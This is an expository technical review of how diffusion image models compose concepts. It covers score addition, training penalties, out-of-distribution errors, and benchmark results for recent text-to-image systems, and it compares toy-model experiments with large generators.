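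The middle row follows Bayes' rule literally, with the unconditional distribution as the background. A small calculation explains why objects are missing. Represent a scene by $n$ numbers, with 1 for an object and 0 for an empty spot. Condition $i$ sets number $i$ to 1 and the rest to 0, and the unconditional distribution is the average of all these conditions. Among scenes in which all $n$ numbers are equal, the Bayes composition gives the highest probability to the one where each number is $1/n$. With nine locations, each number is about 0.11, which is only a faint trace of an object. If the background is an empty scene instead, the most probable value is 1, which is a full object.

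The last row also uses the unconditional distribution, but its scenes are cluttered. Knowing whether one spot contains an object barely helps predict whether the others do, so each condition approximately changes only its own region. Liu and colleagues trained on similar scenes, which helps explain why their method could place several objects.

The theory also covers concepts that don't occupy separate pixels. If some smooth, invertible change of variables gives each concept its own set of features, the composed density is correct in those features, even if those features are unknown. Sampling from that density may still be hard. Bradley and colleagues prove that the ordinary sampler works when the change of variables is a rotation or reflection, but they have no guarantee for other changes.

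Yellow objects differed from the gray background mainly in the blue channel. They composed successfully with blue, cyan and magenta objects, whose blue channel resembled the background's, but failed with brown, gray, green and red ones. More sophisticated samplers also failed on these pairs, so correcting the sampler isn't always enough in practice.

### Conditions that carry other conditions along

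Score addition requires a separate score for each concept, but a network learns these scores from the training data, so they reflect its correlations. If every blue circle in training is large, the score for "blue" also steers samples toward large circles.

*CoInD* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) illustrates the problem with four Gaussian clouds at the corners $(\pm1,\pm1)$ of a square. The training data leave out the cloud at $(1,1)$, so the condition "first value is 1" produces only the cloud at $(1,-1)$, and "second value is 1" produces only the cloud at $(-1,1)$. Adding the two conditional scores and subtracting the unconditional score produces a blob between these two clouds, far from the missing corner.

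Their remedy is a penalty during training. For each image, they pick two of its concept values at random and add to the loss a multiple of

$$\big\lVert s(x\mid c_i,c_j)-s(x\mid c_i)-s(x\mid c_j)+s(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

It is zero when the score for the pair equals the sum that the sampler will use. If the relation holds for all four corners, the score for the missing one must be

$$s(x\mid 1,1)=s(x\mid 1,-1)+s(x\mid -1,1)-s(x\mid -1,-1).$$

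For clouds of equal width, this is the score of a cloud centered at $(1,-1)+(-1,1)-(-1,-1)=(1,1)$, which is correct. As with the empty background, the formula now subtracts what the two sources share instead of an average over all the data.

The table compares ordinary requests for a whole combination to score addition, with and without the penalty. Each figure is the percentage of images that a classifier judged to have the requested values.

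| Training data | Standard, whole request | Standard, added scores | Penalty, whole request | Penalty, added scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits, all combinations equally common | 99.98 | 98.15 | 100 | 99.99 |
| Colored digits, all combinations, uneven | 99.98 | 86.10 | 99.98 | 99.95 |
| Colored digits, 19 of 100 combinations | 33.14 | 7.40 | 68.82 | 52.38 |
| Rendered scenes, one combination and those that differ from it in one concept | 95.88 | 51.56 | 99.57 | 91.10 |
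| Portraits without smiling men | 2.51 | 10.55 | 8.63 | 8.79 |

On the digits and rendered scenes, a standard network did better when asked for the whole combination than when the scores for separate conditions were added. The gap was largest when combinations were missing from the training data, which is when adding scores is supposed to help. The penalty improved both methods, so it may help mainly by improving the network rather than the sampling. Even so, some unseen pairs of digit and color came out right more than 90% of the time and others almost never.

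The portraits were an exception. On the standard network, adding scores worked better than requesting the whole combination, although both did badly. The penalty slightly lowered the accuracy of added scores but made the images look much more like real photographs of smiling men. When Gaudi and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same portraits, the penalty raised accuracy with added scores from 14.19% to 49.15%. Requesting the whole combination was still more accurate, at 56.57% without the penalty and 58.57% with it.

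The penalty enforces the sum at every noise level, but the correct scores for noisy images generally don't obey it. In theory, the network may therefore have to give up some accuracy on its training combinations for consistency. Researchers also need labels for every concept and have to retrain the network to add new values.

### Errors outside the training data

Even with the right formula and a good sampler, the network must estimate scores for images unlike those it was trained on. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* separates the error in these estimates from the sampling error. Its experiments use the conditions with variances $(10,1)$ and $(1,10)$ again but change the background. If the background variance is 1 on both axes, the combined precision is $\tfrac1{10}+1-1=\tfrac1{10}$, so the target has variance 10 in both directions. A typical target point such as $(3,3)$ is three standard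 deviations from the center on at least one axis of every source, so the training data contains few points like it.

The researchers compared learned scores with exact ones. They also tested Feynman-Kac correction, which runs many samples in parallel, weights them to compensate for the sampling error, and repeatedly replaces low-weight samples with copies of high-weight ones. The table gives the distance between the generated and target distributions (lower is better) for networks trained on 10,000 points, averaged over 30 runs.

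| Background variance | Target variance | Learned scores | Learned, corrected | Exact scores | Exact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.066 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.39 | 2.82 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 5.2 | 0.85 | 2.83 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

With a background variance of 1 or 1.1, correction worked as intended with exact scores but made results far worse with learned scores. The reason is clearest at a variance of 1, where each condition changes a different axis, so there is no sampling error to correct. The paper proves that all the weights then stay equal with exact scores. With learned scores, the weights differ only because of the network's mistakes, and the procedure makes more copies of the samples whose weights those mistakes happen to raise.

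"Catastrophic" describes the corrected results better than the uncorrected ones. An error of 0.39 is modest for a target whose standard deviation is 3.2. In the last row, even exact scores gave an error of 0.64 without correction, so sampling probably causes much of the 0.85 error.

The paper also tested pictures of rooms, with about 2,000 images each of empty rooms, rooms with a couch, rooms with a second object and rooms with both. The second object was either a framed painting, which hangs on the wall away from the couch, or a coffee table, which has to fit on the floor with the couch. When rooms with both objects were common in the training mixtures, the network often combined a couch and a painting without correction, and correction helped it combine a couch and a table. When such rooms were rare, couches and paintings sometimes appeared together but more often alone. Couches and tables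 never appeared together in the samples shown, and the images were badly warped. These results come from inspecting the pictures by eye, and the paper reports no accuracy figures for them.

The researchers conjecture from these results that in some settings no sampling method can efficiently reach the target with ordinary conditional diffusion models. The evidence covers only plain score addition and one type of correction. Still, it limits the conclusion of Du and colleagues, because a better sampler can expose model errors that a worse one partly hides.

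The experiments with empty backgrounds seem to contradict this pessimism, since they composed several objects using models trained on images with at most one. The amount of data may explain part of the difference. Bradley and colleagues used 1.55 million images of single objects, almost 200 times the number of room pictures. Their objects also stood at separate locations, where a network with local scores could process each one as it had in training. Sharing one network between conditions may help too. In most of the experiments in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, training a separate network for each condition gave worse compositions, possibly because a shared network makes similar errors for every condition and these partly cancel.

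### A combination the model has not learned

Adding scores can let a model do things it can't do when given a single combined condition, at least for objects in separate places. In Bradley's later experiments with rendered scenes, a standard U-Net trained on single objects drew only one object when the condition marked several locations. Adding the scores for each location avoids this limit because the network only processes conditions like those it was trained on. It still has to denoise unfamiliar images, but each object affects only its own part of the image.

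Size and color are harder to add because they affect the same pixels. Consider a small blue circle, with the large red circle as the background to subtract:

$$s(\text{small red})+s(\text{large blue})-s(\text{large red}).$$

To keep the calculation simple, fix the circle's position on a black canvas and let each distribution be one picture with a little Gaussian variation, equal for all three. The sum is then exact at every noise level, and its most probable image is the small red picture plus the large blue one minus the large red one. With red as (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and blue as (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), the pixels are as follows:

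| Part of the image | Small red | Large blue | Large red | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the small circle | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) |
| Ring between the two outlines | (0, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) | (−0.8, 0, 0.8) |

The center is the right blue. But an image can't have negative red, so the ring comes out as (0, 0, 0.8), which produces a large blue circle with a slightly darker rim. A better sampler or better score estimates wouldn't make the circle small, because the sum can't express that there should be no blue where there is no circle.

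A network that has learned the combination can handle this interaction between size and color. Stronger guidance doesn't replace that learning either. In Park and colleagues' experiments, it helped only after the transition at which other interventions began to work. A simple test of the calculation would be to add the three trained scores at their saved checkpoints. If the calculation holds for circles whose position varies, the sum should keep producing large blue circles even after the network can draw small ones.

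## What carries over to photographs and large text-to-image models

Experiments on photographs give weaker evidence than experiments on synthetic data because researchers have less control over the images. They can still remove every smiling woman from a collection of portraits and train a small model on the rest, but they can't set how much a smile changes the image or keep everything else constant. Evidence from a large text-to-image model that someone else trained is weaker still, because the researchers didn't choose the training images.

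### Faces

Okawa and colleagues trained a model on 15,000 portraits from CelebA, reduced to 48 by 48 pixels, with gender, smiling and hair color as the concepts. As on the cube of shapes, accuracy rose first for held-out combinations at distance 1 and later for the one at distance 2. Some combinations never reached full accuracy, which they attributed to limited training time.

Oddly, the model learned a held-out combination at distance 1 before it learned the training combinations. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of women in the data, which could explain why the model learned a combination showing women before one showing men. But some of the training combinations presumably showed women too, and the model should have learned those at least as early. The scoring may have contributed, since the classifier for smiling misclassified about 14% of real portraits. If its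 errors favored one answer, combinations with that answer would have scored too high from the start.

The paper also describes the hair colors inconsistently, as black and blonde in one place and black and brown in another. Black and brown differ much less than black and blonde, so the experiment can't show whether the model learned hair color when the concept signal for hair color would predict.

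Park and colleagues trained the same kind of diffusion model they had used for colored circles on 30,000 portraits per class, at 64 by 64 pixels, holding out smiling women. After the early phase of generating unsmiling women, the model's images turned toward the correct corner of concept space, much as they had for the small blue circle. In the main text, Park and colleagues write that the model learns to generalize after this turn, but in the appendix they report a substantial remaining bias toward the training data and no full generalization after 2 million steps. As the images got closer to one requested value, they moved away from the other.

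Two million steps is 100 times the length of a standard run with circles, and about 1,400 passes through the 90,000 training portraits. Too little training is therefore a less convincing explanation for failure here than it was for the toy models. Gaudi and colleagues' standard network also failed at nearly all ordinary requests for smiling men, the combination withheld from training. The portrait results match the toy models' early behavior, in which the model first generates a combination from its training data instead of the requested one and then moves away from it, but not their nearly perfect final results.

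In Park and colleagues' experiment, which left images of women wearing hats out of training, ordinary conditioning still failed to produce them after 2 million training steps, whereas the latent intervention worked from about 500,000. The gap between the two methods is at least 1.5 million steps, compared with about 2,000 for the small blue circle.

This is the best evidence that hidden capabilities aren't limited to colored circles. As before, one could object that the intervention amplifies a response that is present but too weak. Photographs add another problem, because every hat in the training portraits was on a man. A direction that adds a hat may also add short hair or a beard, and a classifier that has to choose between "male" and "female" could miss that the image mixes features of both.

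### Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3

Training a large model from scratch for each experiment is impractical, so Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. They used about 1,500 pairs of images and captions from SPEC, a benchmark with realistic objects and backgrounds. Some captions state a relation, such as a donut above a teddy bear, and others state a number, such as six benches.

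The training loss fell on both tasks, but accuracy rose on relations and declined on counting. The same happened with different learning rates and sizes of the added weights. Jeong and colleagues consider this consistent with their experiments on rendered scenes, where counting also got worse while the loss kept falling.

The results agree less closely than they seem to. In the rendered scenes, counting deteriorated with 10,000 training images, but with 2,000 the models copied whole scenes and counted almost perfectly. A set of 1,500 images is closer to 2,000, so we would expect good counting if fine-tuning worked like training from scratch.

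The decline in Stable Diffusion 3's counting during fine-tuning doesn't establish that the toy models' results carry over to large models. Stable Diffusion 3 could already count to some extent, so it may have lost some of what it learned from its original data. Its text encoders were frozen, whereas the toy models learned theirs during training. LoRA also limits how much a model can change, and perhaps how easily it can memorize. The test prompts were the same as the training prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure performance on held-out combinations. For anyone fine-tuning a large model, the experiment does show that lower training loss doesn't guarantee better counting.

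### Prompting pretrained models

Sethi and colleagues gave eight openly available models prompts that resemble their toy tasks. Some prompts asked for red circles on a white background and specified one of ten counts, nine grid positions or six diameters between 10% and 90% of the frame's width. To test rotation, other prompts asked for an arrow pointing in one of eight compass directions. Counts and positions had to match the prompt exactly, but diameters could be off by up to 25% of the requested size and angles by up to 22.5 degrees.

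| Model | Position | Rotation | Count | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein | 89.4% | 74.4% | 58.0% | 16.7% |
| Shuttle 3 | 61.2% | 31.7% | 49.2% | 16.7% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 32.2% | 35.6% | 41.0% | 20.0% |
| PixArt-Σ | 11.1% | 13.8% | 32.5% | 26.7% |
| PixArt-α | 11.1% | 13.8% | 32.0% | 31.7% |
| HunyuanDiT | 11.1% | 18.1% | 30.0% | 22.8% |

The other two models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, scored below 17% on position and rotation. A model that put every circle in the same cell would score 11.1%, or one in nine, on position.

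No model followed the requested size. Sethi and colleagues shuffled the requests among the images to measure how well each model would score by chance. No model beat its chance score on size, not even PixArt-α at 31.7%. The tolerance was so wide that one fixed diameter could count as correct for several requests. When the requested diameter grew by 10% of the frame's width, the measured diameter grew by less than 1%.

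This result is weak evidence of whether the models can draw circles of different sizes. People rarely write captions that give an object's diameter as a share of the picture, so the models may never have learned what such a phrase means. The toy networks received an exact radius with every training image. Sethi and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores, since the ranges and tolerances also differ.

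High scores are also hard to interpret. FLUX.2 klein put 89.4% of its circles in the right cell, but nobody outside its developer can say which positions and phrases were in its training data. So the test can measure how well a model follows a request, but not how far it generalizes.

Okawa and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for colored pandas, and Park and colleagues asked a model for a yellow strawberry and got a red one. These examples are weaker evidence still, because they were chosen to illustrate failure and nobody knows how many differently colored pandas or strawberries were in the models' training data. Park and colleagues also show that exaggerated prompts can help Stable Diffusion 1.4 with unusual combinations, but they present this as a proof of concept, without the checkpoints that made the experiment with circles informative.

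### The strongest generators in late 2026

Many developers report scores on GenEval, a benchmark from 2023. According to *UniEvo-VL* (2026), it has 553 prompts in six categories, including counting, position and binding two colors to two objects. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) collects published results from several generations of models, and *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) adds a score for Google's Nano Banana 2.

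| Model and year of release | Counting | Position | Color binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| GPT-Image-1 (2025) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Nano Banana 2 (2026) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

Models have improved since 2022, but differences among the top GenEval scores mean little. *LLaDA-Image* (September 2026) warned that GenEval rankings can differ greatly from human preferences and that the scores are saturating. Some developers also train on prompts in GenEval's format, which may partly explain why Qwen-Image beats a newer commercial system at counting.

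GenEval2 uses longer prompts, with three to ten elements each. In September 2026, *SenseNova-U1.5* reported that Gemini-3-Pro-Image (the model Google calls Nano Banana Pro) scored 0.97 on attributes, 0.84 on position, 0.74 on counting and 0.47 on verbs, with an overall score of 0.59. Even a model that got each element right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all the elements of a ten-element prompt right only about 60% of the time.

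The best systems have therefore nearly solved simple color binding, which was also the easiest of the three tasks in the rendered scenes. Less familiar bindings remain difficult. *DynEval* (2026) reported in July that models of every quality level had trouble with size relationships that contradict everyday experience, and interpreted this as a sign that the models rely on what objects usually look like. This resembles the red default in Park and colleagues' triangles, although *DynEval* did not control the training data.

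Text-to-image models miscount mostly at higher numbers. *NumBench* (August 2026) tested nine systems on requests for up to 100 objects. A request for 51 raccoons often produced far fewer. The paper attributes this partly to a lack of space, which makes objects collide and merge. Objects also collided and merged when Sethi and colleagues' small networks had to combine shape with count.

Relations are hardest when another requirement depends on them. In October, *LogicVal* (2026) reported that Gemini-3-Pro-Image scored perfectly on most prompts about plain attributes and numbers. But when a prompt required every object in a given relation to another to have some property, Gemini-3-Pro-Image succeeded 20% of the time and GPT-Image-2 never did. The scores move in steps of 20 percentage points, which suggests very few images per type of prompt, so small differences between models aren't reliable.

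The hardest of these tests is *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), published in October. It has 801 prompts written to make the best models fail, such as one for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. Under strict scoring, an image must meet every requirement to pass.

| System | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D reasoning | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1% | 11.2% | 23.9% |
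| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2% | 18.4% | 14.9% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3% | 12.5% | 33.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8% | 26.7% | 40.5% |

These low scores are by design and don't indicate how often ordinary requests fail. They may also be slightly out of date, because GPT-Image-2.5 dates from September 2026 and OpenAI released a successor on November 4 (*Introducing Images 2.6*, 2026).

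### Obstacles to a direct comparison

Missing information about the training data affects almost every explanation of these results. For example, Jeong and colleagues counted number phrases in LAION-2B captions and found that Stable Diffusion 3 draws the correct number of objects more often when that number is common in the captions. Larger numbers are both rarer and harder to draw, so this correlation doesn't show that the rare numbers need more examples. Only the researchers' controlled experiments can separate rarity from difficulty, and in those experiments the complexity of the scene mattered more than imbalance in the training data.

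Text encoders are another obstacle, but in the toy studies their effect seems to depend on the task. Sethi and colleagues' network interpolated far worse when a sentence encoded by CLIP replaced the numerical radius. Jeong and colleagues found that CLIP made little difference to their main results, and that a frozen encoder trained to keep the concept values apart barely improved accuracy on held-out combinations. The findings are compatible because Sethi and colleagues tested unseen radii between the trained ones, while every color, number and direction in Jeong and colleagues' held-out combinations was familiar. An encoder that loses the order of numbers hurts the first task much more than the second. For large models, a better encoder might therefore help with unfamiliar quantities and still leave unfamiliar combinations unsolved.

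Developers increasingly use other models to write detailed captions for training images. This could fix one of the problems in the toy experiments. If the captions always say "red strawberry", the model may be less likely to learn red as part of the meaning of "strawberry". But better captions don't add yellow strawberries to the training images. Jeong and colleagues also point out that even dense, accurate captions cover only a small part of all possible combinations.

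A language model may plan the picture before the image model draws it. Hu and colleagues measured how much this can matter by changing only the prompts. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 6.5% to 55.8% on tasks that require a calculation, such as choosing which faces the dice should show. A smaller rewriting model brought almost no overall gain, so longer prompts alone weren't enough. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's rewrites didn't improve results on spatial tasks.

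*Think, Plan, Paint* (2026) describes a single model that plans a layout before drawing, and reports results close to Nano Banana Pro's on a standard benchmark for combining concepts. Such a planner can turn an unfamiliar request into a more familiar one. Bradley's networks, for instance, could draw more objects than they had seen in training when given a location for each. The toy experiments concern only the network that draws, so a success by the whole system doesn't refute their findings. A failure doesn't confirm them either, since the planner may have caused it.

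GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to draw the picture instead of using an image model. It scored higher than every image generator in the test, although its results were less attractive. Outsiders often don't know how the closed image generators are designed, and some may not be pure diffusion models.

The open models tested by Hu and colleagues are also much larger, with up to 20 billion parameters, about 900 times as many as the standard network in Sethi and colleagues' experiments. Making that network about 14 times larger didn't consistently improve its extrapolation, but this is weak evidence about a 900-fold increase. Large models also train on far more varied pictures. In the toy studies, adding new combinations helped, while adding images of the same combinations often didn't. A bigger web dataset adds both at once.

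### Small models as model organisms

Okawa and colleagues' comparison with mice and fruit flies is a reasonable defense of simple experiments. Small and large diffusion models share a training objective and often a type of network, so a toy study can show that this kind of training can produce an effect, such as an ability that ordinary prompting does not bring out, and can suggest where to look for it in larger models.

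The analogy between toy models and fruit flies is weaker for numbers and for predictions about particular models. Fruit flies and humans have a common ancestor, so a biologist who finds a gene in one can look for its counterpart in the other. With a toy model, researchers have to find the counterpart in a large model before the analogy provides much evidence. Park and colleagues made a start by showing that CLIP, the encoder used in several real systems, arranges descriptions of combined concepts roughly like the corners of a cube. That supports their picture of concept space, but CLIP doesn't generate images, and the arrangement doesn't show when a generator learns to use it.

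Two-valued concepts make high coverage almost unavoidable, a drawback similar to the one Jeong and colleagues see in continuous inputs. Linking all the values of two such concepts takes 75% of the combinations. Linking 1,000 nouns and 100 adjectives could take as little as 1.1%, so the cube can't show what happens when nearly all combinations are missing.

The objection most weakens the optimistic results. A network that learns all eight combinations from four gives little reason to expect the same with thousands of values, and accuracy fell when Jeong and colleagues moved to ten values and withheld more combinations. The objection matters less for the failures, because adding values and objects usually makes the task harder, but the objection about scale matters more for them, because a larger network with more varied data might not fail in the same way.

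Sundara Rajan and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with whole classes removed. An experiment between the two extremes could instead remove a combination, such as every photograph of a black dog on snow, while keeping black dogs elsewhere and other dogs on snow. Researchers could compare a network trained this way with one trained on the same number of photographs including the combination, at several network sizes and with saved checkpoints. This would test whether the findings about the order of learning and hidden capability hold for realistic images. The main difficulty would be finding every photograph that shows the combination.
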